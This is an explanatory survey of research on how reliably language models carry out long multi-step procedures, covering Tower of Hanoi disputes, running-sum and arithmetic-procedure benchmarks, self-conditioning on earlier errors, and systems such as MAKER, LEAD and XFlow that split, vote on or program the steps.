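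Critics also objected that nobody would do this work by hand. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports a few conversations about River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it simulated its first plan, found a mistake, and went on to solve the puzzle with 20 pairs. GPT-4o, also with Python, ran a faulty plan and presented an invalid solution.

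Shojaee and colleagues answer that asking for a program would not test how well a model follows steps by itself. Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. A program is the better choice for someone who just wants a Hanoi solution. But the model's own accuracy over many steps matters in the many office procedures with steps that are hard to program, such as matching a scrawled invoice to a supplier.

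Khan and colleagues also point out that compounding alone could produce a collapse. With 99.99% accuracy per move, a model would still complete a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. But in the reported results, the error rate per move seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. Even if a "nearly perfect" score at five disks meant only 90%, the same accuracy per move would give 42% at eight disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero. With 12 disks, it sometimes went wrong before move 50, although it had got past move 100 with ten. Random choice of tokens was not the main cause of the failures, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at temperature zero.

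The study shows that the thinking models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a couple of hundred dependent moves, even when given the method. This does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning, and an engineered system that handled each move separately has since completed over a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error.

### Long problems made of easy steps

*LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, applies the same idea to 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, and solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that can take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can do each step separately, but when the benchmark was released, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. If the steps formed a simple chain, a model that got each one right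 99% of the time would solve about 10% of problems with 230 steps.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the scores are a starting point and only weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The model also has to plan its route through the steps, so the problems aren't rote. *SokoBench*, which uses simplified versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, also requires planning. Thinking models did steadily worse on it once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

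Tests like these usually allow only a single answer, whereas someone doing the work would check it along the way. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24 of 84 logic puzzles in a single answer. It solved 28 when it could make moves one at a time, check the board for broken rules and correct itself. That gain was small, but some models that did poorly with a single answer gained as much as 30 percentage points.

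### Where the run went wrong

An exact-answer test scores a wrong total the same whether the model made an addition error at the third entry or the last, or added everything correctly and then miscopied the result. Frequent checks would help with an early addition error, while a final comparison with the calculated total would catch the copying mistake.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a seven-disk Hanoi run by Qwen3-4B, a small model. Its first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which the rules forbid, and then it wrote 40 more moves from that illegal position. At move 63 it wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg, although the shortest possible solution takes 127 moves. A reader who trusted that claim might miss the failure. Checking the final answer would reveal the failure, but finding the step that caused it required checking each move.

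A model's working can also contain mistakes when its final answer is correct. Dziri and colleagues examined written working for four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data. They found at least one error in the working in 82.3% of the cases where the final answer was right. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the products, so its answer did not depend on the working. An office that kept such working as an audit trail would have a false record of how the model reached the correct total.

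## Tests in which the model is given every step

Even when given the solution program, a model solving the Tower of Hanoi has to work out which disk moves next. Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler test that gives the model every step, so it only has to look up a number and add it to a total.

### The running sum

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and a few worked examples. It keeps a running total, starting at zero, of the values of the words it is sent. In the researchers' sample conversation, the first message contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the correct reply is 57. The next message contains "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the correct reply is −39. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

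In the first experiment, each message named one word, and the models had to reply with only the total, without showing any working. The researchers tested two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, in sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the connection strengths set during training). All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 words. The horizon-length formula implies that its step accuracy averaged about 95.5% or less over those 15 steps, so its accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones.

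Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, even though the small ones already had all the knowledge they needed. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a large model may contain several circuits that do the same calculation, so that their errors partly cancel out. But a smaller model improved very little when they took a majority vote among several of its answers.

They also tested the parts of the task separately. Over long runs, models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers. When the messages supplied the numbers and the model only had to add each one to its last total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when the model also had to look up each number. The decline therefore came mostly from having to keep a total up to date while doing something else. Formatting errors explain only part of it, since they occurred in only about one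 sample in ten. Qwen3-8B made them more often because it wrote its working inside the space reserved for the answer.

### How far a model gets in one reply

Sinha and colleagues then put the whole list of words in a single message and searched for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than six words. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not manage four, while its thinking version, R1, managed over 100. The strongest commercial thinking models of 2025 went further:

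| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from the horizon-length formula, which assumes a constant error rate. At GPT-5's implied rate, an employer who wanted 99 correct totals out of 100 could give it lists of only about 98 words.

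The researchers tested each of these models on just 20 to 50 lists. If a model gets 16 lists out of 20 right, its true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The small gap between Claude and Grok may therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be explained that way.

In theory, a model can add up a list without working through it in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of two-by-two matrices (grids of numbers), where order matters. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Written reasoning again improved results greatly, so the benefit isn't limited to addition.

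### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as models worked further down the lists. A correct addition to a wrong total still counts as a correct step, so the models made new mistakes more often, as well as carrying old ones forward.

One possible cause is that the text was getting longer, and another is that it contained more of the model's own mistakes. These increase together in an ordinary run, so the researchers separated them by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They made a chosen share of these replies wrong and measured accuracy at the hundredth message. Every version of the history had the same number of messages, so differences in accuracy between versions came from the errors. If accuracy fell between the first message and the hundredth even when the history was entirely correct, the drop came from length.

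Both causes mattered. Smaller models lost accuracy even with a correct history, and they lost more as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models handled length much better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at the hundredth message when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors to the history. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

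The researchers suggest that larger models still make more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones because training rewards predicting a likely continuation of the text. After a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Models use the same skill to pick up a format from a few examples, and larger models are better at it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the effect, not its cause.

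Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at the hundredth message stayed level even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each message afresh. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

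That last observation suggests that the cure requires more writing with every message, because a model that ignores its earlier totals presumably has to rebuild the sum from the words. The amount of writing is manageable after 100 entries but would be very large after 10,000.

Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step, although the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the history, which may have affected the result. The evidence that thinking stops self-conditioning comes only from the Qwen3 family. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) also reports that thinking models are less likely to start checking their own work when the input is lengthened with extra material. Inserting an instruction to check everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy.

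Sinha and colleagues also tried telling models to verify the previous total before each new step. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra writing filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent messages worked better, because a model can't imitate errors that are no longer in its context. Deletion suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but it would remove a figure that a procedure needs again 50 steps later.

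Models behave similarly on other tasks. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small programming models on retrying problems they had failed. Models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters did better when they started afresh than when they were shown their failed program. Showing them correct solutions to other problems, which added about as much text, did not hurt their performance, so the added length was not the cause. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

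Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a useless search may be imitating its earlier behavior or may be unable to find a better approach.

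### Procedures with up to 95 stated steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested procedures that mix all four arithmetic operations and refer back to earlier results. The whole procedure is in the prompt, along with two input numbers. One of their examples, with inputs 5 and 8, runs as follows:

| Step | Instruction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | S1 and S2 | 5 and 8 |
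| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 13 |
| 2 | S4 = S2 × S3 | 104 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 13 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 − S2 | 5 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 × S6 | 40 |

The researchers generated 55,000 such problems of 5 to 95 steps and gave them to 15 models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They scored the first answer in each reply and, where a model showed its working, checked every step against the model's own earlier values.

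| Measure | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error | 89% | 28% |
| First errors that came from losing track of values or steps | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Wrong answers with no readable answer at all | 28.8% | 43.1% |

The second and third rows cover the ten models that showed intermediate steps in at least half of their replies.

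Accuracy fell a long way, but much less than it would have if every step carried the same risk of error. In that case, 63% at five steps would mean practically zero at 95. The average combines very different models and problems, including tiny models that nearly always fail and additions that good models nearly always get right. The 20% therefore describes the test as a whole, but few of the individual models in it.

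Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but as procedures got longer, a growing share of first errors came from using the wrong earlier value, swapping two values or skipping a step. Many replies to long procedures also stopped before the last step or never gave an answer in the required form. An employer would notice a missing answer but could easily miss a step skipped in the middle of a long calculation.

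Models also sometimes reached the right answer despite a wrong step. For seven of the ten models, this happened in 12% to 20% of the problems, much as Dziri and colleagues had seen in long multiplication. Even among replies with the right number of "Step" lines, only 36.9% had every step correct.

Panda and colleagues varied how far back a step could reach for its inputs. In the easiest setting, each step used only the previous result and the second input. In the hardest, it could use any of the last seven results. They report that moving from the easiest setting to the hardest reduced average accuracy by 23.85 percentage points. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, accuracy on problems that all mixed the four operations fell less, from 32.4% to 22.1%. Most of that decline occurred by the point where steps could reach back four results. The share of first errors caused by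 a wrong input rose from 14.8% to between 22% and 26% once a step could use more than one recent result. Office procedures also require finding earlier results, such as when a form calls for the amount from line 4.

### What lowered the scores

Some features of the test made the models score lower than they would on ordinary office arithmetic. Repeated multiplication produced numbers with up to 191 digits, and accuracy was almost 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Large numbers don't explain the whole decline, though, because accuracy fell from 59.6% for the shortest procedures to 33.6% for the longest even in problems where every value stayed below 100.

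The researchers deliberately left in problems that divide by zero or produce values too large for the computer to represent. These made up roughly 4% to 7% of problems, and removing them changed no model's accuracy by more than half a point.

The tolerance for rounding mattered more. Panda and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%. By that standard, Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed 52% of steps before its first error. With a 1% tolerance, it completed 85%. Many of its mistakes were therefore approximations, which might be harmless in an engineering estimate but would be unacceptable in a ledger that has to balance to the cent.

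The prompt also contained contradictory instructions, to give all the intermediate steps and to output only the final answer. The highest-scoring model overall, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its replies and often gave its answer almost at once. Its score of 60% may partly reflect how it interpreted the instructions. Each model attempted each problem only once, but there were so many problems that chance has little effect on the averages.

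The choice of models is a greater limitation. Twelve of the 15 have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a commercial frontier model. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, gives some idea of how much that matters. It tests models on questions about networks in which tokens move from place to place according to fixed rules. On the easy questions, the three largest models in Panda and colleagues' test scored between 32% and 39%, where guessing would get 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% at its highest reasoning setting. Those questions require search as well as rule-following, so the scores can't be converted into step accuracy, but they do show that the 20% average is not an estimate of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

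### Why the reported lengths differ

The tests gave very different results: 15 words for Qwen3-32B, 2,176 for GPT-5, and one correct answer in five at 95 steps. Much of the difference comes from written reasoning. Qwen3-32B had to answer immediately, while GPT-5 could reason at length before giving a single total. The steps also differed, since adding a two-digit number is easier than dividing decimals, and a sum never requires the model to find an earlier result by name.

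The two studies roughly agree on similar tasks. Panda and colleagues report separate results for easy problems, in which the inputs were between 0 and 1 and each step used only the previous result and the second input. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.8% of these right, compared with 56.6% across the whole test. The procedures averaged 50 steps, so this is about one error in 1,500 steps, close to the rate implied by Claude 4 Sonnet's result on the running sum.

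The number of steps in each message also affects performance, but the effect differs between models. Sinha and colleagues held the total number of steps constant and varied how many they put in each message. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short messages, while Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long messages and badly with those in between. An office deciding whether to send invoices one at a time or in batches of 50 would have to test the model it intends to use.

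The running-sum results cover models only up to 2025. Commercial models have improved greatly since then, so the best current ones can probably do well over 2,176 steps. It is not known how many more they can do, or whether they still self-condition when they answer without thinking.

### Carrying exact values between tools

A model with a calculator still has to keep track of the results. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this with MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint. MD5 scrambles four large numbers over 64 rounds, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had tools that did every calculation exactly. It only had to call them in the right order and copy the numbers from one call to the next, 196 times.

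On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs there produced none, because they looped, stopped early, or were development runs that the researchers had aborted. The 62% figure therefore overstates how often someone starting the job would get a correct result. Still, completing all 196 calls correctly 62% of the time implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call, which is good for a model with only about 5 billion parameters active at a time.

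The tools made no mistakes. Runs failed when the model passed on a wrong number, most often while moving the four values to their new positions after a round. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, and all seven failed. When Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, most failures still came from values being passed on incorrectly.

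Success also depended on the hosting software, which a customer might never see. If it deleted gpt-oss-120b's reasoning between calls, the run failed. Moving the same text into the visible reply didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. Qwen3 thinking models did well in the running sum even though the software deleted their earlier reasoning, but there the words needed to rebuild the total were still in the conversation. The gpt-oss-120b model seems to have been using its reasoning to keep its place in the procedure.

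### Recovering from an error

Models rarely corrected themselves within a single reply. When Panda and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere in the reply, instead of scoring only the first answer, average accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how a model responds to a planted counting error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed ledger records one at a time and numbered each reply. Without a planted error, it never miscounted in 20 runs of 400 records. Serval then raised the number in one of its replies, around record 100, by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When a line before each later record gave the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two records.

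Correcting the count once was much less dependable than supplying it before every record. In a harder version, Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, and the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs. When the correct count was also given before every record, the model made no counting errors. In a third set of runs, the correct count appeared only once, just after the first mistake. The model miscounted in 15 of these runs. The count became correct again and stayed correct to the end in only four of them, and in five it never recovered.

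The reminders came from a program that kept the true count, and an office could easily write a similar program to count rows. It would be harder to supply a trusted value for something only the model tracks. More reminders are not always better. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, in every run the model mishandled duplicates within the first 25 records.

In other cases the model calculates correctly but no longer has the number it needs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) limited how many earlier results a model could see. None of the 45 errors in one 64-step run was a new miscalculation. Nineteen occurred at steps where an input was missing, and 26 came from reusing a wrong result. In tasks that required recalling a stored value, restoring the missing value raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100% in all four models tested, while adding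 an irrelevant value of the same length left it at 0%.

Recovery is therefore easy once the model is given the right value. Otherwise, it has to rebuild that value from earlier results. In 88 attempts at this, the model chose which results to read and the harness did the arithmetic. The model succeeded in 69 of them, and in the other 19 it stopped before it had everything it needed.

Asking a model whether it is sure does little to find its mistakes. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when their reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. Right and wrong reasoning differed much more clearly in the models' internal activity, but the researchers could not use that signal to correct the errors. A company running an open-weight model might still use it to choose which results a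 person should check.

After an agent saves a wrong value, editing the conversation does not fix the saved data. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 runs in which an agent had just saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. The models got 66% of the next few items right after a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history.

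In the running sum, a correct history helped because the total existed nowhere else, whereas here the wrong value was still in the saved data and a clean history hid it. The task also involves some judgement, and most runs used up their limit of 24 further steps, so the agents might have repaired more if they had been allowed more steps. But the problem also arose in the original runs, without any interference. Agents declared 1,074 tasks finished in those runs, and in 393 of them the data contained a wrong value that the agent's own tools had confirmed as saved. Checking that each save had gone through would not have caught those errors, because the saves had worked.

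## Systems that split, vote on or program the steps

Computer networks and memory chips use error-correcting codes to find and repair flipped bits. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The model inside it gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so on its own it would have about an even chance of failing within the first 700 moves.

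### One call per move

MAKER makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a short strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position. The harness copies both into the next call and drops the rest of the reply, so call 500,000 is about as short as the first and contains none of the model's earlier working.

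For each move, MAKER collects several replies and counts each one as a vote for the answer it gives. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other.

It also discards replies that show signs of confusion, which means those that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, for instance by leaving a disk out of the new position. About one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one of these long replies, the model considered moving disk 2 although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then counted three legal moves where the strategy should have left exactly one, and went back and forth until it reached the 2,048-token limit for early votes.

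The researchers first measured error rates on samples of moves. Small non-thinking models did about as well as thinking models, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and set k to 3, so the run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. Few moves needed more than three votes, so the first three accounted for nearly all the cost. The researchers estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they had tested. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but they found its hosting service less dependable.

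### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p, and that all its wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Since the factor is the same for every winning sequence, the chance that the right answer wins is

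1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting every move right is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Moves decided wrongly | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
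| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the cost by a third and makes success nearly certain, where failure had been likely. Each further vote added to the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. MAKER could use k = 3 because gpt-4.1-mini's error rate is below the 1% assumed here. At one error in a thousand steps, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with k = 3.

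Voting needs small steps. At 99% accuracy per move, a reply containing 100 moves would be entirely right only 37% of the time, and most of the wrong replies would match no other reply. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, voting on replies of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves with the same k, and voting on replies of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

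### When the voters share a mistake

The formula holds only if the votes are independent and every move is equally hard. Suppose the model gets one particular move in the million right only 30% of the time. The right answer then wins the vote on that move 7% of the time at k = 3 and 0.02% of the time at k = 10, because a longer vote favors whichever answer the model gives most often. One such move would barely change the model's average accuracy, so the average would not reveal the problem.

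MAKER's run had a milder problem with correlated errors. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves. Both were wrong on many more when the software accepted long replies, especially if it also repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the number.

Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. The wrong replies moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model mistook the first disk in the list, 14, for the top one. The wrong replies differed in where they wrote disk 13 in the new position, so they counted as two rival answers, and the right answer eventually pulled ahead of both. MAKER did not discard the wrong replies because their format was correct. A few lines of code that checked each move against the rules of the puzzle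 would have rejected them, but the experiment was meant to test the models without such help.

A pilot test would probably miss a move like that. Before the full run, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors were independent, but a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move out of a million.

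A vote among different models, rather than copies of one model, can still fail because the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Leading models, including ones from different companies, made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Both studies concern knowledge and judgement, where models may have learned the same misconceptions, so slips in rote steps could be less alike.

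### LEAD and the hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps that defeat voting in a far shorter task. They used Checker Jumping, the puzzle about swapping two rows of counters, and put a complete strategy in the prompt. With 13 counters on each side, the solution takes 195 moves. The table shows how often two models finished without an error when they made one call per move, when they added voting with a lead of three, and when they used the researchers' own method, LEAD:

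| Model | Counters per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 counters per side, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. Length can't explain that pattern. The models got most moves right almost every time, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, so the wrong move won the vote. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move.

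The models usually chose the right move and then wrote the new board incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to drop a red counter from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Models have the same trouble copying repetitive text. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each counter its own number, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they did not test this. Both mistakes change the length of the board, so a version of MAKER's format check would probably catch them. The voting system in this comparison had no such check.

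Splitting a task into single moves makes these errors permanent. A model that is given only the current board cannot detect that an earlier call lost a counter, so it continues from the wrong board. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. The best step size also depends on the model. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves per call than when it made one at a time.

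LEAD first takes several independent votes on the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts each remaining sequence as a vote on the move being decided, until one answer leads by three. This works because a move that is hard at the start of a reply can be easy in the middle of one. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

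LEAD can catch an error only before it commits to the move, and only if the first votes disagree. On the largest puzzles, the first votes from GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers had to raise the number of first votes to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens than voting alone. With 13 counters per side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt, or 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per attempt with voting alone.

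The hard moves mostly differed from model to model, which suggests that a vote among different models would work better on this puzzle than on Colombian law. Pushkin and Abbé proposed such a vote but did not test it.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied agents in three kinds of work and also reports that recovery matters more than the number of errors. It attributes failures on long tasks mainly to agents not noticing their first mistake. Finding that mistake afterwards is also hard. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best model located only 11% of the errors in records of agents' work.

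### What people supplied, and what a short program could do

People did much of the thinking in MAKER. Meyerson and colleagues defined a step as one move, wrote the strategy into every prompt, and worked out what information each call needed. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the system's task as "flawless execution of a known plan" in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

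Models can supply some of the strategy and the splitting themselves. When given no strategy, models most often suggested the one used in the prompts. In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini split problems into parts itself and voted on the splits. It got every five-digit by five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to split, however, because each model call needs only the current position and the last move. In bookkeeping, matching a payment to an invoice might depend on any of several hundred earlier entries, and somebody has to decide which of them to show the model.

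Critics of Shojaee and colleagues had already objected that a short program solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to know whether models could carry out a very long procedure, and the puzzle let them check every move. An office with a fully specified calculation should still use a program. Brooker thinks it matters more whether systems built with models can solve the puzzle than whether models can solve it alone, and says such systems have been able to for several generations of models.

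*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared written reasoning with handing the steps to a tool on exact multi-step problems. The tool gave better results at every length it measured. In the failed attempts at written reasoning, the model mixed up the current state in 35% of cases, misapplied an operation in 27% and stopped too early in 21%, all mistakes that a correct program avoids.

### Letting a program control the order of steps

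A model can write a program that then runs without any further calls to the model. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), one model call produces a plan built from ready-made components. Ordinary code checks that the components fit together, turns the plan into a Python program and runs it. The model may produce a different valid plan on the next request, so an office with a monthly job would do better to reuse a tested program than to generate a new one each month.

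Many procedures also contain steps that are hard to program, such as finding the amount due in a supplier's email. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes leaving those steps to the model and using code for loops, branches, the order of steps and error handling. A model told to process 400 emails may stop at 380, but a loop in a program will call the model once for each email.

In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version. The person defining a workflow writes a document that combines ordinary prose with short formal declarations. For expense claims, the declarations might specify that the employee uploads receipts, code computes the total, a claim with missing receipts goes back to the employee, and a complete one goes to the manager. Software compiles the document into a program and rejects the document if, for example, it refers to a stage that doesn't exist.

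The program shows the model only the information declared for the current stage. It treats the model's output as a proposal and checks that it has the right type and comes from a source entitled to supply it. If the author has required approval, the program waits for that too. Later stages can then rely on the value. If an earlier value changes, the program recalculates whatever depends on it.

Li and colleagues tested XFlow on simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent had to follow a company's policy:

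| Model | Domain | Followed the rules: without → with XFlow | Succeeded and followed the rules: without → with XFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retail | 96.5% → 100% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Airline | 91.8% → 100% | 56.2% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Telecom | 77.2% → 82.5% | 43.3% → 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retail | 95.6% → 99.1% | 83.7% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Airline | 87.8% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 80.4% |
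| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Telecom | 63.7% → 100% | 63.1% → 100% |

The largest gain came where DeepSeek-V4-Flash already completed 99.1% of the tasks but broke a rule in more than a third of them. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, completed 56.1% of the telecom tasks both with and without XFlow. Controlling the steps helped models follow procedures more correctly, but it did little for a model that could not do the tasks. The scored rules came from the same policies that XFlow enforced, which probably explains some of the improvement. On questions about long documents and on software repair, XFlow raised scores by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

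Other systems address particular weaknesses of models. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) describes one that turns an office's written procedure into a program and shows the model only the part it is working on, about 570 characters instead of about 10,000. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes one that marks a step as done only when it gets a receipt, such as a tool's output bearing the current work-order number, and not when the agent merely writes that it has finished.

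### Errors that remain

A correct program will not lose a running total, swap two steps, or stop partway through the rows and report success. If each model call sees only its own document, a mistake on one can't influence how the model reads the next. But if an instruction is wrong, the program will apply it to every row.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how much can depend on one line of code. A question asked which companies had used more cash in investing than their operations had brought in. A system without XFlow included Texas Instruments, which had an investing figure of 1,253 and an operating figure of 849, even though the question had explained that a positive investing figure means cash came in. With XFlow, one line of code counted cash as used only when the investing figure was negative. The program excluded Texas Instruments and found two companies that the other system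 had missed. If the sign in that line had been reversed, the program would have been wrong about every company. A model that translates instructions into a program can make such an error itself. In the system that uses receipts, mistakes in translating the instructions pass into the list of steps uncorrected.

Programs written by models are particularly weak at handling unusual inputs. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of such programs, reports that they frequently fail on edge cases or on constraints specific to the problem. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of 86,726 errors in model-written code, notes that unhandled edge cases are hard to detect because the program may still work on ordinary data. For example, a program that skips every amount in brackets would pass a test on a ledger containing only receipts.

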